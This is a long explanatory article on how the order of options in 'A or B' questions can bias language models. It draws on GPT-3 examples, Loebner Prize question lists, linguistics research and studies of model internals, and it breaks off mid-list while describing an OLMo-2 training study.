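# Answer-position bias in "A or B" questions: how option order can give away the correct answer to a language model

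## What an "A or B" question asks of a language model

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its position among the options. The simplest place to look for it is the "A or B" question, which names two options and asks for one of them. If the people who write such questions tend to put the correct answer second, anyone who always picks the second option will do well without knowing any of the answers. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to give a probability to each possible next word, could easily pick up this habit.

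A small example dates from July 2020. The software engineer Kevin Lacker had early access to GPT-3, a language model from the company OpenAI, and he wrote up his conversations with it as *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. (In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation alone.) Five of his common-sense questions began with "Which is heavier":

| First option | Second option | GPT-3's answer | Correct? |
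|---|---|---|---|
| a mouse | an elephant | an elephant | yes |
| a mouse | a toaster | a toaster | yes |
| a toaster | a pencil | a pencil | no |
| a paper clip | a can of soda | a can of soda | yes |
| a football player | a car | a car | yes |

GPT-3 named the second option every time. It was right on four questions and wrong on the one where the heavier option came first.

Lacker interpreted this as patchy common sense. He thought a human would score close to 100%, and he suspected that GPT-3 got the toaster and pencil question wrong because probably no web page compares their weights. That guess is reasonable, but it would also predict a wrong answer to the mouse and toaster question. A web page comparing those weights is also hard to imagine, yet GPT-3 got that question right.

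A more mundane explanation fits all five answers. Under this explanation, the last-option rule, the model always chooses the option named last. Someone who didn't know what a toaster is would have given the same answers by following this rule. Knowledge and the rule give the same answer to four of the questions, so only the question about the toaster and the pencil can distinguish them, and five answers are too few to show which explanation is right.

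### From question to answer

GPT-3 only continues text. It receives the question as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by probability, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

When the options are "a toaster or a pencil", the reply starts with "A" either way, so the model chooses between them at the second word. When the options are "a mouse or an elephant", it chooses at the first word, because "An" rules out the mouse. Anything that raises the probability of "pencil" at the second word can produce that answer, even if the model doesn't compare the two weights. This could be facts about pencils, the word's position in the question, or the earlier answers in the session, which were part of the text GPT-3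 was continuing.

An "A or B" question names two options, and one of them has to come first. Linguists call this an alternative question, and it can't be answered with yes or no, as *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) notes in a comparison of models' judgments across languages. The model has to answer by naming one of the options. Some other tests avoid putting the options in order. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) ran multiple-choice tests of GPT-3 by giving it a context and comparing how probable each option was as a completion of that context. When the context doesn't list the options, they have no order.

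Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, offer a convenient way to think about the mixture. They treat the probability of an answer as a product of two parts, one for what the option is and one for the slot it occupies. With only two options, this comes down to multiplying odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{second})}{P(\text{first})} = \frac{c_2}{c_1} \times \frac{s_2}{s_1}$$

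Here $c$ is the support an option gets from its content and $s$ the support it gets from its slot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that content favours the toaster, the correct answer, over the pencil by 3 to 1, while the slots favour whichever option comes second by 4 to 1. When asked about "a toaster or a pencil", the model answers "pencil" with odds of 4 to 3, or 57% of the time. When asked about "a pencil or a toaster", it answers "toaster" with odds of 12 to 1, or 92% of the time, even though the support from content is the same. This example assumes that the effects of content and slot separate cleanly. Real models may well violate that assumption, but the example shows why a swap test (asking the same question twice with the options exchanged) is much more informative than asking once.

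A language model can choose the wrong option even when it can supply the facts needed to choose the right one. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions of Lacker's kind, such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, in both orders. They separately asked the same models for the underlying figures (river lengths, mountain heights and city populations). Ranking the items by a model's own figures gave the right answer substantially more often than the model's direct choice did. They then built a balanced set of questions in which order, fame, word association and the model's own figures varied independently. Of the three surface cues (order, fame and word association), order was the strongest in every model. The small model Qwen3-1.7B was about twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it favoured,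 though the paper's measure doesn't show whether that position was first or second. GPT-3's answer about the pencil is therefore weak evidence that it lacked the relevant facts about toasters.

GPT-3 is a limited guide to the models of 2026. It was a plain text predictor. OpenAI trained it on some 300 billion tokens, about four fifths of them from web pages and most of the rest from books, and Brown and colleagues used it without further training for particular tasks. Developers now also train their models to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and many current systems write out their reasoning at length before they answer. If a model has already written that a toaster weighs a kilogram or two and a pencil a few grams, its final answer follows a text that contains the comparison, and the order of the options in the original question has less influence on it.

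Measurements support this. When Lehmann and colleagues prompted their models to reason step by step, models of every size followed their own figures more closely. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, found pronounced position bias in small models and almost none in models that reason at length before answering.

### Facts, preferences and letters

In the question "Which is heavier, a mouse or an elephant?", the elephant is the correct answer and the mouse, the wrong option, is the foil. "Would you rather have tea or coffee?" has no foil because neither option is wrong. The order of the options may still affect the model's reply, but it can't inflate a score because there is no correct answer to score the reply against.

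How to measure the bias depends on whether the question asks for a preference or a fact. For a preference question, one can randomise the order and count how often each position is chosen. For a factual question, the same count can mislead, because an answerer who knows the facts will often pick the second option if the correct answer is often there. *PerSo* (2026), a test of social intelligence that includes a choice between two persuaders, showed its human annotators mostly items with the correct answer second, and the paper warns that their choices partly reflect being right. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by putting the correct answer in each position in turn and reporting the gap between the best and worst accuracy. With two options, that gap is the difference between accuracy when the correct answer is first and when it is second.

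Many tests mark their options A, B, C and D, and a model may then also show label bias, a tendency to favour an option because of its letter or number, whatever its position. In an ordinary list the second option is always B, so label bias and position bias look identical. The system in *PageRecall* (2026) chose D for 22 of 50 questions and A for only 8, but D was also the last option, so the counts do not show whether the system favoured the letter or the end of the list. Moving the correct answer to a different position does not separate the two biases, because its letter changes too. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges this problem in its own experiment, and the test that Li and colleagues ran has the same limitation.

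To separate the effect of an option's letter from that of its position, Zheng and colleagues first shuffled the letters, so that B could label any option, and then removed them. They measured how much a model's rate of finding the correct answer varied with the answer's position, as a standard deviation in percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the figure was 5.5 with the usual list, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. Most of the variation in that model evidently came from the letters. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) randomised letter and position independently on survey questions and likewise found that models, particularly smaller ones, tended to favour the letter A more strongly than the first position.

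More recently, in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) concluded instead that the bias on the items tested comes first from an option's position and second from its label. Ovcharov showed models the answer options from a Ukrainian examination for judges while hiding the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first option about 9% of the time whether the labels were Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits. However, a dislike of first labels would produce the same numbers, because the first option carried the first label of its series in all three versions. Zheng and colleagues also saw no remarkable drop in bias when they replaced A, B, C and D with digits, and they found out how much the bias depended on labels only when they removed them.

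Lacker's questions did not label the options with letters (the "A" and "B" in "A or B" stand for the options themselves). Label bias therefore cannot explain GPT-3's five answers, and results from lettered exams are only an indirect guide to questions like his. When Zheng and colleagues removed the letters, the remaining bias was slight in some models and strong in others, with little regularity.

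### When 50% is the chance score

Someone who answers a set of "A or B" questions by tossing a coin will get about half of them right. But 50% is the expected score for anyone who knows nothing about the subject only if the order of the options carries no information about which one is correct.

Suppose the correct answer stands second in a share $p$ of the questions, and that someone who pays no attention to content picks the second option at a rate $q$. The expected score is

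$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If the test is balanced, $p$ is one half, the last term vanishes, and every such strategy scores 50%. Tossing a coin scores 50% on any test, because $q$ is one half. In every other case the score differs from 50%. Always picking the last option makes $q$ equal to 1, so the score is $p$, which is four out of five on Lacker's five questions. A weaker preference for the second option has a much smaller effect. If 60% of the correct answers come second and a guesser picks the second option 70% of the time, the score is 54%. A guesser who favors the first option on the same test scores below 50%.

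Ovcharov's exam shows the same thing with four options, where the nominal chance score is 25%. The correct answer is A in 28.9% of the 11,990 questions, so always answering A scores 28.9%. On a subset of 8,128 of them, with the questions hidden, the small model Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92% of the time and scored 29.2%. Its habit of answering A would have given it 28.7% on that subset even if it could not recognise correct law from the options alone, so most of its margin over 25% is not evidence that it can.

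### Three separate claims

The formula depends on both how often the question writer puts the correct answer in a given position and how often the model picks that position. Evidence about one doesn't establish the other, and neither is enough on its own to judge a test score.

The claim that writers tend to name the correct answer second (the second-position regularity) is about $p$, and so about texts and the people who write them. One can test it without a model by counting how often the correct answer comes second in large collections of questions. It comes second more often than first in Lacker's own set, but that set has only five questions, all by one writer.

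The claim that a given model prefers the second option is about $q$, and establishing it requires a swap test or a set of questions with balanced order. We can't infer the preference from writers' habits, because the model may have learned from text in which the pattern was faint or mixed. Finding the preference would not prove that writers caused it, either. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, for example, mentions the possibility that a model favours the last option because it is the most recent thing in the text.

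The claim that order inflated a particular score requires more evidence than the other two. The test must put the correct answer in one position more often than the other, and the model must favor that same position. The model must also have been likely to get some of the questions wrong otherwise, because a model that reliably answers correctly in either order gains nothing from a convenient one. The direct check is to score the same model on the same questions with the correct answer in each position equally often. Lacker's post includes none of the five questions with its options reversed, so the order may have raised GPT-3's score of four out of five, or GPT-3 may have scored that well without its help.

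## Where the correct answer falls in questions that people and models write

Complete lists of questions are the best starting point for checking whether people who write "A or B" questions tend to put the correct answer second, because nobody picked those questions to make a point about order.

The Loebner Prize left several such lists. It was an annual contest for chatbots in the form of a Turing test, which ran from 1991 to 2019. In some years the organisers chose the finalists by putting the same questions to every entry. The University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011), the web page of that year's host, gives the lists for 2010 and 2011, with 42 questions between them. Four of the 42 are factual "A or B" questions:

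- Which is larger, a pineapple or a pine tree? (2010)
- Who is shorter, John or Sue? (2010, after the statement that John is taller than Mary and Mary taller than Sue)
- Which is larger, an ant or an anteater? (2011)
- Who is youngest, Steve or Jane? (2011, after the statement that Dave is older than Steve and Steve older than Jane)

The correct answer comes second in all four questions. If the writers had tossed a coin to decide each order, the chance of this would be 1 in 16.

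That figure overstates the evidence, because the four option orders were probably not chosen independently. Exeter announced that the 2011 questions would be "similar in nature" to those of 2010, and both lists include a size question about two things whose names begin alike and a puzzle about three people in a row. If the 2011 writers copied the order of the options along with the form of the question, there were only two separate decisions, and two random choices would both put the correct answer second one time in four.

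Both lists also contain the question "Are you a human or a computer?", which doesn't belong in the count because the true answer is second for a chatbot and first for a person. The questions about cats or dogs and about white or black coffee ask for preferences, so they don't belong in the count either.

The later lists add no "A or B" questions to the four. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) gives all 20 questions for that year, and none has this form. None of the 20 questions for 2017 does either, according to *turing test 2017 results* (2017), a blog post by the developer of the chatbot Arckon. The developer had expected such questions and had changed Arckon to answer "Which is bigger, X or Y?" without adding small talk.

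### A tally of fifteen questions

There are more examples outside the complete lists. In *My Loebner Prize Contest 2008 Reflections*, Mohan Embar, who wrote the chatbot Chip Vivant, reproduces the sample questions from the 2007 contest rules, two of which are factual "A or B" questions. He also mentions a question about a Boeing 747 as typical of those that appealed to him when he was reading about the contest, and repeatedly uses one of his own about an orange and the moon. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's first question in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News* is about a shoebox. A contest judge asked the chatbot Mitsuku to compare a mountain with a lion.

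| Origin | Question | Position of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Loebner Prize 2010 | Which is larger, a pineapple or a pine tree? | second |
| Loebner Prize 2010 | Who is shorter, John or Sue? | second |
| Loebner Prize 2011 | Which is larger, an ant or an anteater? | second |
| Loebner Prize 2011 | Who is youngest, Steve or Jane? | second |
| Loebner Prize 2007 | Which is faster, a train or a plane? | second |
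| Aaronson | Which is bigger, a shoebox or Mount Everest? | second |
| Lacker | Five questions beginning "Which is heavier" | second in four, first in one |
| Loebner Prize 2007 | Which is larger, a grape or a grapefruit? | second |
| Embar | Which is bigger: an orange or the moon? | second |
| Embar, as a typical question | Which is larger: a 747 or my big toe? | first |
| A judge, to Mitsuku | Which is bigger, a small mountain or a big lion? | first |

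The rows down to Lacker's contain eleven questions, and the correct answer is second in ten of them. The last four rows split evenly, which brings the total to 12 out of 15, so the proportion depends considerably on where the search stops. Because the questions came from a search for examples, not a random sample, it would be a mistake to calculate how unlikely 12 out of 15 is and treat the result as a test.

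The fifteen questions also have fewer independent origins than the table suggests. The 2007 rules include a puzzle in which John is older than Mary, Mary is older than Sarah, and a friend called Harry likes tennis. The 2010 list has John, Mary and Sue, and a friend called Bob who likes tennis. In 2011 the friend is Chris and the sport is football. Evidently each list was a model for the next. Embar built Chip Vivant to answer the 2007 questions, so the question about the orange and the moon probably derives from the one about the grape and the grapefruit. Seven of the fifteen questions may therefore share one origin, and five more come from Lacker.

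A proper test would count the positions of correct answers in a large question set built for another purpose. HotpotQA is a good candidate because it is public and includes thousands of comparison questions, which crowd workers wrote about pairs of Wikipedia articles. 2WikiMultihopQA would be less useful because its developers generated the comparison questions from templates, so the order of the options may reflect a program rather than a human habit. If the correct answer actually came second 60% of the time, about 200 independent questions would usually be enough to distinguish that from 50%. Without such a count, the idea that correct answers tend to come second is a plausible conjecture supported by a handful of examples.

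### Why a writer might name the wrong option first

Suppose the regularity is real. There are several possible causes, and they have different consequences for other questions.

A writer who knows the answer may put the wrong option first, perhaps without thinking about it, so that the listener has to wait for the other option. Someone who hears "Which is heavier, an elephant" can answer before the question is over, but not if the mouse comes first. If this is the cause of the bias, the correct answer should tend to come second whatever the question is about.

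The writer may be ordering the options from small to large, as in "a mouse or an elephant". When the question asks for the larger thing, this order puts the correct answer second, which is an unintended side effect.

**The writer may prefer to put the shorter name first.** Linguists have studied this preference in word pairs such as "salt and pepper". William Cooper and John Ross argued in 1975 that both meaning and sound influence the order, and that the word with fewer syllables tends to come first. Sarah Bunin Benor and Roger Levy tested these ideas in 2006 on 692 pairs from collections of English text. They found that meaning, rhythm and word frequency all help predict the order, while the finer details of sound matter less than linguists had thought. Their best statistical models predicted the order of a little under 80% of the pairs, so these tendencies have many exceptions.

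This research supports "short before long" more strongly than "small before large". Fixed phrases such as "great and small" put the word for the larger size first. The pairs that Benor and Levy studied were also joined by "and", and nobody had to choose between the two words. A question writer, unlike someone who writes "salt and pepper", has a reason to think about which option is correct.

**The writer may be repeating an order already in the question.** The Loebner puzzles list three people in order and then name two of them in the same order. "John is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than Sue" leads naturally to "John or Sue". Whether the correct answer comes second then depends on the adjective. The 2010 puzzle asks who is shorter, so the answer is Sue. If it asked who is taller, the answer would be John, in first place. The 2007 version asks for the oldest of the three, who is John,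 the first person listed, but it isn't in the tally because it names no options after the question.

Something similar may explain the exception in Lacker's set. He wrote the question about a toaster and a pencil after one about a mouse and a toaster. Speakers often mention familiar things before new ones, which would put the toaster first even though it is the correct answer.

Writers may instead put the correct answer first because they thought of it first. Someone who wants to ask about something heavy may think of an elephant before looking for something to compare it with, then write the options in that order. A count over many questions would measure the net effect of all these tendencies, which could differ between pub quizzes, school tests and chatbot conversations.

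The tally gives a little evidence about which of these causes is at work. Apart from the two puzzles about people, it contains thirteen comparisons of size, weight or speed. The option with fewer syllables comes first in six of them and second in four, and the options tie in the other three. "A football player or a car" and "a pineapple or a pine tree" both put the longer name first and still have the correct answer second, so a preference for putting the shorter name first can't explain much of the pattern in these questions.

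Saving the correct answer for last and ordering the options by size are much harder to tell apart. All thirteen comparisons ask for the larger, heavier or faster thing, so the wrong answer is always the smaller, lighter or slower one, and both explanations predict the same order.

The two puzzles about people ask for the lesser end of the scale ("shorter" and "youngest"). Ordering from small to large would put the correct answer first ("Sue or John" and "Jane or Steve"), but the writers put it last. This is evidence that size isn't the only cause, though the puzzles had already named the man first, and English writers have traditionally put men before women in such pairs.

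### What "Which is lighter?" would reveal

Questions that ask for the smaller thing are the simplest way to separate the causes. The table shows how someone would write two questions about the same animals if only one cause applied.

| Cause | "Which is heavier ...?" | "Which is lighter ...?" |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the answer back | a mouse or an elephant (answer second) | an elephant or a mouse (answer second) |
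| Small before large | a mouse or an elephant (answer second) | a mouse or an elephant (answer first) |
| Short name before long name | a mouse or an elephant (answer second) | a mouse or an elephant (answer first) |

If writers deliberately put the correct answer second, they swap the animals when the adjective changes. If they instead order the animals by size or by length of name, the order stays the same and the correct answer moves to first place.

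In practice several causes may operate together. Let $p_h$ be the share of "heavier" questions in which the correct answer comes second, and $p_l$ the same share for "lighter" questions. Suppose that holding the answer back adds an amount $f$ to both shares, while ordering by size adds $s$ to the share for "heavier" and takes $s$ away from the share for "lighter". Then

$$f = \frac{p_h + p_l}{2} - \frac{1}{2}, \qquad s = \frac{p_h - p_l}{2}$$

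If the correct answer came second in 80% of "heavier" questions and 60% of "lighter" ones (invented numbers), a habit of putting the correct answer second would add 20 percentage points to the 50% expected by chance. A habit of naming the lighter item first would add another 10 points in "heavier" questions and subtract 10 in "lighter" ones. This calculation assumes that the two effects add up, which may be only roughly true.

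A pair such as a mosquito and a whale can show whether a writer orders options by size or by name length. A writer who puts small things first will write "a mosquito or a whale", and one who puts short names first will write "a whale or a mosquito". The order of the mouse and the elephant doesn't show which rule a writer follows, because the smaller animal also has the shorter name.

One could test this in a small experiment by showing each participant two pictures side by side, in random positions, and asking them to write a question about which thing is heavier or which is lighter. Each participant should write only one question, or at least only one about each pair, so that the order in one question can't carry over into the next, as it may have done with Lacker's toaster.

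If writers tend to put the smaller thing first, the correct answer could come second more often across a whole collection, even if nobody deliberately saved it for last. English speakers normally use the adjective for the greater end of a scale when they ask a neutral question. "How heavy is it?" doesn't suggest that the thing is heavy, whereas "How light is it?" suggests that it is light. People therefore probably ask "Which is heavier?" more often than "Which is lighter?". Suppose 90% of comparison questions ask for the greater thing and writers put the smaller thing first 80% of the time. The correct answer would then come second in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of all questions, but in only 20% of those that ask for the lesser thing.

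How well the last-option rule works therefore depends on the cause of the bias. If writers save the correct answer for last, the rule works for both "heavier" and "lighter" questions. If they list options from smallest to largest, it works for "heavier" but does worse than chance for "lighter". An overall count of answer positions in HotpotQA would not distinguish these causes, so it would also need to be broken down by adjective.

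### Questions in conversation

Conversation analysts, who study recordings of talk in detail, have described some of the ways speakers order the options when they ask "A or B" questions. One practice resembles the second-position regularity. Koshik (2005), in *Alternative questions in conversational repair*, describes people who correct someone by asking a question in which the first option picks out the error and the second offers a correction. If a learner says "I goed home", for instance, a teacher might ask "Goed or went?" The learner can reject the correction, but Koshik notes that this may come across as an awkward response, the kind that speakers tend to delay or soften.

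In a correction of this kind, the better answer comes second because the teacher repeats the error already in the conversation and then adds the better answer. This reason doesn't apply to "Which is heavier, a mouse or an elephant?", because that question doesn't follow an error. Koshik describes how the practice works but doesn't count how often it occurs. The same form of question also has other uses, such as when a listener who didn't quite catch a word offers two possible hearings of it. There is no reason to expect the right one to be second.

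In ordinary questions the asker doesn't know the answer, so they can't place it deliberately. *Alternative questions and their responses in English interaction*, a study of everyday American English, found that people confirm either option without difficulty. The sociologist Harvey Sacks had earlier proposed that speakers like to put an answer right next to the thing it answers, which might suggest that people would confirm the second option more readily, since it is nearer to the reply.

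The same study notes that an "A or B" question sounds like a yes-or-no question until the speaker reaches "or". In one of its examples, a speaker asks whether a man eats meat or only chicken, and the listener could have answered after "meat". People usually ask yes-or-no questions to confirm a guess. If a speaker starts with the most likely guess and then adds an alternative, the true answer should come first more often than second. This is an inference, and the study doesn't count answer positions to test it. But it is a reason not to assume that everyone who asks a question places the answer where quiz writers do.

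Speakers also put an option last, next to the reply, to emphasize it. Antaki and Kent (2015) studied adults who give children a choice between behaving and facing a consequence, as in the invented example "Put that down or you're going to your room." They argue that the adults put the bad option last because it stands out more there. Practitioners who assess children for psychiatric conditions tend to use the opposite order. When one of two descriptions is seriously negative, they usually put it first to make it harder to choose. In both cases, speakers choose the order for its effect on the listener, regardless of which option is true. A collection of real conversations could therefore easily contain strong ordering habits without the correct answer tending to come second.

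### How people place answers in multiple-choice tests

The evidence is better for multiple-choice tests, where positions in the list of options are easy to count. In their 2003 paper *Guess Where*, Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel examined where test writers put the correct answer. People writing a single question with several options put the correct answer in the middle of the list up to three or four times as often as at the ends. People guessing the answer to a single question also favour the middle.

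This shows that people do not place answers at random even when nothing in the question requires a particular order. Attali and Bar-Hillel describe the habit as hiding the correct answer, which resembles the idea that a quiz writer holds it back. However, a habit of avoiding the ends of a four-option list can't guide a writer who has only two options, since both are ends. The study therefore makes it more plausible that writers have ordering habits, but it doesn't show whether they would put the correct answer first or second in an "A or B" question.

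Attali and Bar-Hillel also found that the preference for the middle almost disappears from the answer keys of real tests. Test makers look at the whole key and deliberately even it out. Nobody does this for questions that come up one at a time, such as Lacker's, and the Loebner organisers had only two factual "A or B" questions a year to even out. Any natural habit of order should therefore be easier to see in these questions than in a professional exam. But professional exams are not always balanced, and Ovcharov's Ukrainian examination for judges had a surplus of correct As.

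### How models place answers when they write the questions

Language models now write many test questions, and they also tend to favor certain positions for the correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write questions with four lettered options, some about school subjects and some about BBC news articles. Five models that can process images also wrote questions about pictures. The content did not restrict where the models could put the correct answer.

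Models from the same family tended to put the correct answer in similar positions. Llama models mostly favoured A when they wrote questions about school subjects or pictures. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to favour B, and Gemini models B and C. Almost all of the models made D the correct answer less often than the other letters. Only Gemini's pattern looks much like the human preference for the middle. The shortage of Ds is the opposite of what one would expect from a writer who saves the correct answer for last.

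Tang and colleagues then asked the models to spread the correct answers roughly evenly across the four letters. The answer keys became more even, especially for models that reason at length before writing. DeepSeek-Reasoner and Gemini 3 Pro came close to a perfect balance on the news questions, while smaller models' keys remained uneven. Like human test makers, the stronger models can suppress this bias when they consider the answer key as a whole.

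The researchers also tested whether a model chooses the correct answer's position before it writes the options. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each word, while it was writing the question, and trained a small classifier on them to predict which letter would be correct. The classifier did better than guessing at random or always naming the most common letter. However, these models had been told to balance their answers, so some may have chosen the next letter based on the letters they had already used.

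An intervention on the small model Llama 3.2 3B gave more direct evidence. The researchers took the model's activations at a chosen word or punctuation mark within each question and calculated the average difference between questions with answer B and questions with answer A. They then added that difference to the activations while the model was writing 200 questions whose answer had been A. In the best case, the correct answer moved to B in about 22% of them. So the model's activations while it writes a question can influence where it puts the correct answer.

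In the test closest to an ordinary "A or B" question, the researchers removed the letters and had the models write four unlabelled possible answers and state which was correct. The correct answers shifted towards first place across the models. This fits the idea that a writer who thinks of the answer first will also write it first, and it runs against the second-position regularity. But listing four answers is a different task from fitting two into a sentence, where a writer can hold one back until after "or". The experiment had no two-option questions, so it doesn't show which order a model would choose for the mouse and the elephant.

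## How training on text can teach a model to prefer one position

Suppose 70% of the answered "A or B" questions in a model's training text name the correct answer second. The figure is hypothetical, because there is still little evidence that human writers have any such habit, but it helps show how a model could learn one from them.

During training, a program runs the model over existing text. At every token it computes a penalty, called the loss, from the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

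$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{actual next token})$$

The loss is measured in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.693 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6 nats. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, then moves on to more text.

The loss doesn't depend on why a prediction was good. Take a model that recognises an "A or B" question but knows nothing about the two options. If it gives each option a probability of 0.5, it loses 0.693 nats at the word where the two possible answers diverge. If it gives the second option 0.7 and the first 0.3, its average loss is

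$$0.7 \times (-\ln 0.7) + 0.3 \times (-\ln 0.3) = 0.611$$

The model has reduced its loss by 0.082 nats per question without learning anything about toasters. Giving the second option a probability above 0.7 would increase the loss. At 0.9, the average loss would be 0.765 nats, which is worse than treating the options as equally likely.

Training therefore pushes the model's probability towards the actual frequency in the text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a general version of this argument: if scaling a model's favoured probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, the loss isn't yet at a minimum, and further training should correct the probabilities. GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy well after pretraining, the initial stage of learning from text. Later training with rewards can make this match worse.

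Suppose a model gives the second option a probability of 0.7. If the software around the model samples tokens according to their probabilities, the model names the second option 70% of the time. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model names the second option every time, which is the last-option rule. A probability of 0.51 would have the same effect if the model had no other information.

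A habit that weak would be hard to learn, though. When a share $p$ of the correct answers comes second, learning this lowers the model's loss by roughly $2(p-\tfrac{1}{2})^2$ nats for $p$ near one half, which is 0.02 nats at 60% and only 0.005 at 55%. The reduction applies to only one word per question, and only when the text also contains the answer. A model can learn how people order options from quiz questions without answers, but not which position is usually right.

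### When position outweighs knowledge

Most models have learned at least a little about toasters and pencils. If that knowledge and the order of the options are independent clues to the answer, the best prediction comes from multiplying the odds that each clue gives.

In "a toaster or a pencil", position favours the pencil by 7 to 3. If the model has weak evidence, 3 to 2, that the toaster is heavier, the combined odds are

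$$\frac{P(\text{pencil})}{P(\text{toaster})} = \frac{7}{3} \times \frac{2}{3} = \frac{14}{9}$$

The model gives "pencil" a probability of 61%. If its evidence favors the toaster 9 to 1, the odds of "pencil" to "toaster" become 7 to 27, and it gives "toaster" 79%. The table also shows the results with the options swapped.

| Evidence for the toaster | "a toaster or a pencil" | "a pencil or a toaster" |
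|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | pencil, 61% | toaster, 78% |
| 9 to 1 | toaster, 79% | toaster, 95% |

Position decides the answer whenever the model's own evidence is weaker than 7 to 3, or 70% certainty. Above that, the order changes the probabilities but not which answer is most likely. A model with this bias could therefore answer correctly about mice and elephants, where its evidence is strong, and still fail on toasters and pencils, where its evidence is weak.

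The model can learn correctly from the text and still get the toaster question wrong. If 70% of correct answers come second, multiplying the odds gives the lowest average loss available to a model with that evidence. The toaster question is among the 30% whose correct answer comes first.

Position also helps a model less as the model learns more. The next table shows the average loss for models whose other evidence points to the correct option with varying reliability, with and without the 70% habit as an extra clue.

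| Reliability of the model's own evidence | Loss from evidence alone | Loss with position added | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no knowledge) | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.594 | 0.079 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.295 | 0.030 |
| 99% | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.003 |

Results from a different kind of model fit the idea that option order matters most where knowledge is weak. *Maya a1* (2026) reports results for a model that chooses an answer in one step instead of writing it word by word. Reordering the options could change its answer to 54% of the questions in the third where it was least confident, 16% in the middle third and 8% in the most confident third.

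It is convenient to assume that the correct answer's position is independent of the question's wording, but this is probably not quite true. If writers order options by size, a model would need separate position odds for "heavier" and "lighter", and a swap test using only one of these adjectives would give a misleading picture of the model's position bias.

### How a network could copy the last option

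To follow the last-option rule, a network has to find the second option in the text and repeat it. GPT-3 and most later language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token and update it in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A single head could carry out the rule by moving information from the noun after "or" to the start of the answer and making that noun more probable.

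The best-known copying components are induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied in detail. They continue a sequence that has appeared before. If a text contains "Kevin Lacker" and later "Kevin" again, an induction head makes "Lacker" more probable. This takes two heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer records, at each token, which token came before it. At "Lacker" it records "Kevin".
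2. When "Kevin" appears again, the induction head looks for a token whose recorded predecessor is "Kevin", finds "Lacker", and raises its probability.

The circuit works for any pair of tokens, so it works even on a name that wasn't in the training data. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads formed abruptly early in training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Disabling these heads in small models removed much of that ability, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

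Copying evidently involves more than a few attention heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined. Disabling the strongest one clearly reduced copying in three of them, but the effect was weak or undetectable in the GPT-2 family. Disabling the part of the same layer that processes each token separately did at least as much damage. Words of several tokens may also need different heads from single tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified some heads that copy whole words and others that copy token by token.

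Plain induction would not favor either "toaster" or "pencil". Once the reply has begun with "A", that word matches two places in the question, "a toaster" and "a pencil" (if the network ignores the capital letter). The circuit supports both nouns, so a preference for the later match must come from something else.

Models are poor at deliberately choosing which occurrence of a repeated item to use. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, gave Llama and Qwen models strings of letters and digits and asked for the character next to a given one. The models did fairly well at naming the following character when the given one occurred once, but they struggled when it occurred several times and they had to use its first or last occurrence. Even so, a slight preference for the last occurrence would be enough to bias a model's answers to questions on which it has no strong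 evidence.

Models can represent "the second one mentioned". Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists of facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth" and asked what one person eats. Zhou measured how the model's internal state changed when the question moved from the first fact to the second, and averaged this change over many lists. Adding the average change to the model's internal state during a question about the first person in a new list could make the model answer with the second person's food. In lists of four facts, changes of this kind produced the intended answer 84% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma-3-4B and 36% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random changes of the same size almost never did.

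This retrieval by position works best at the ends of a list, and both options in an "A or B" question are at an end. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in nine models that positional retrieval weakens in the middle of long lists, where the models rely more on the words themselves.

In these list experiments, however, the text states the answer, and position helps the model find it. Lacker's question doesn't state which object is heavier. A model could use the same mechanism to follow the last-option rule, but the experiments don't show that any model does.

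### A position phase during training

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how models acquire a position preference. It examines OLMo-2, a family of four language models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The developers of OLMo-2 published its training text and many checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

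The researchers used nine comparison tasks:

- the area of countries
- the area and the population of U.S. states
- the birth year of well-known people
- the release year and the box-office takings of films
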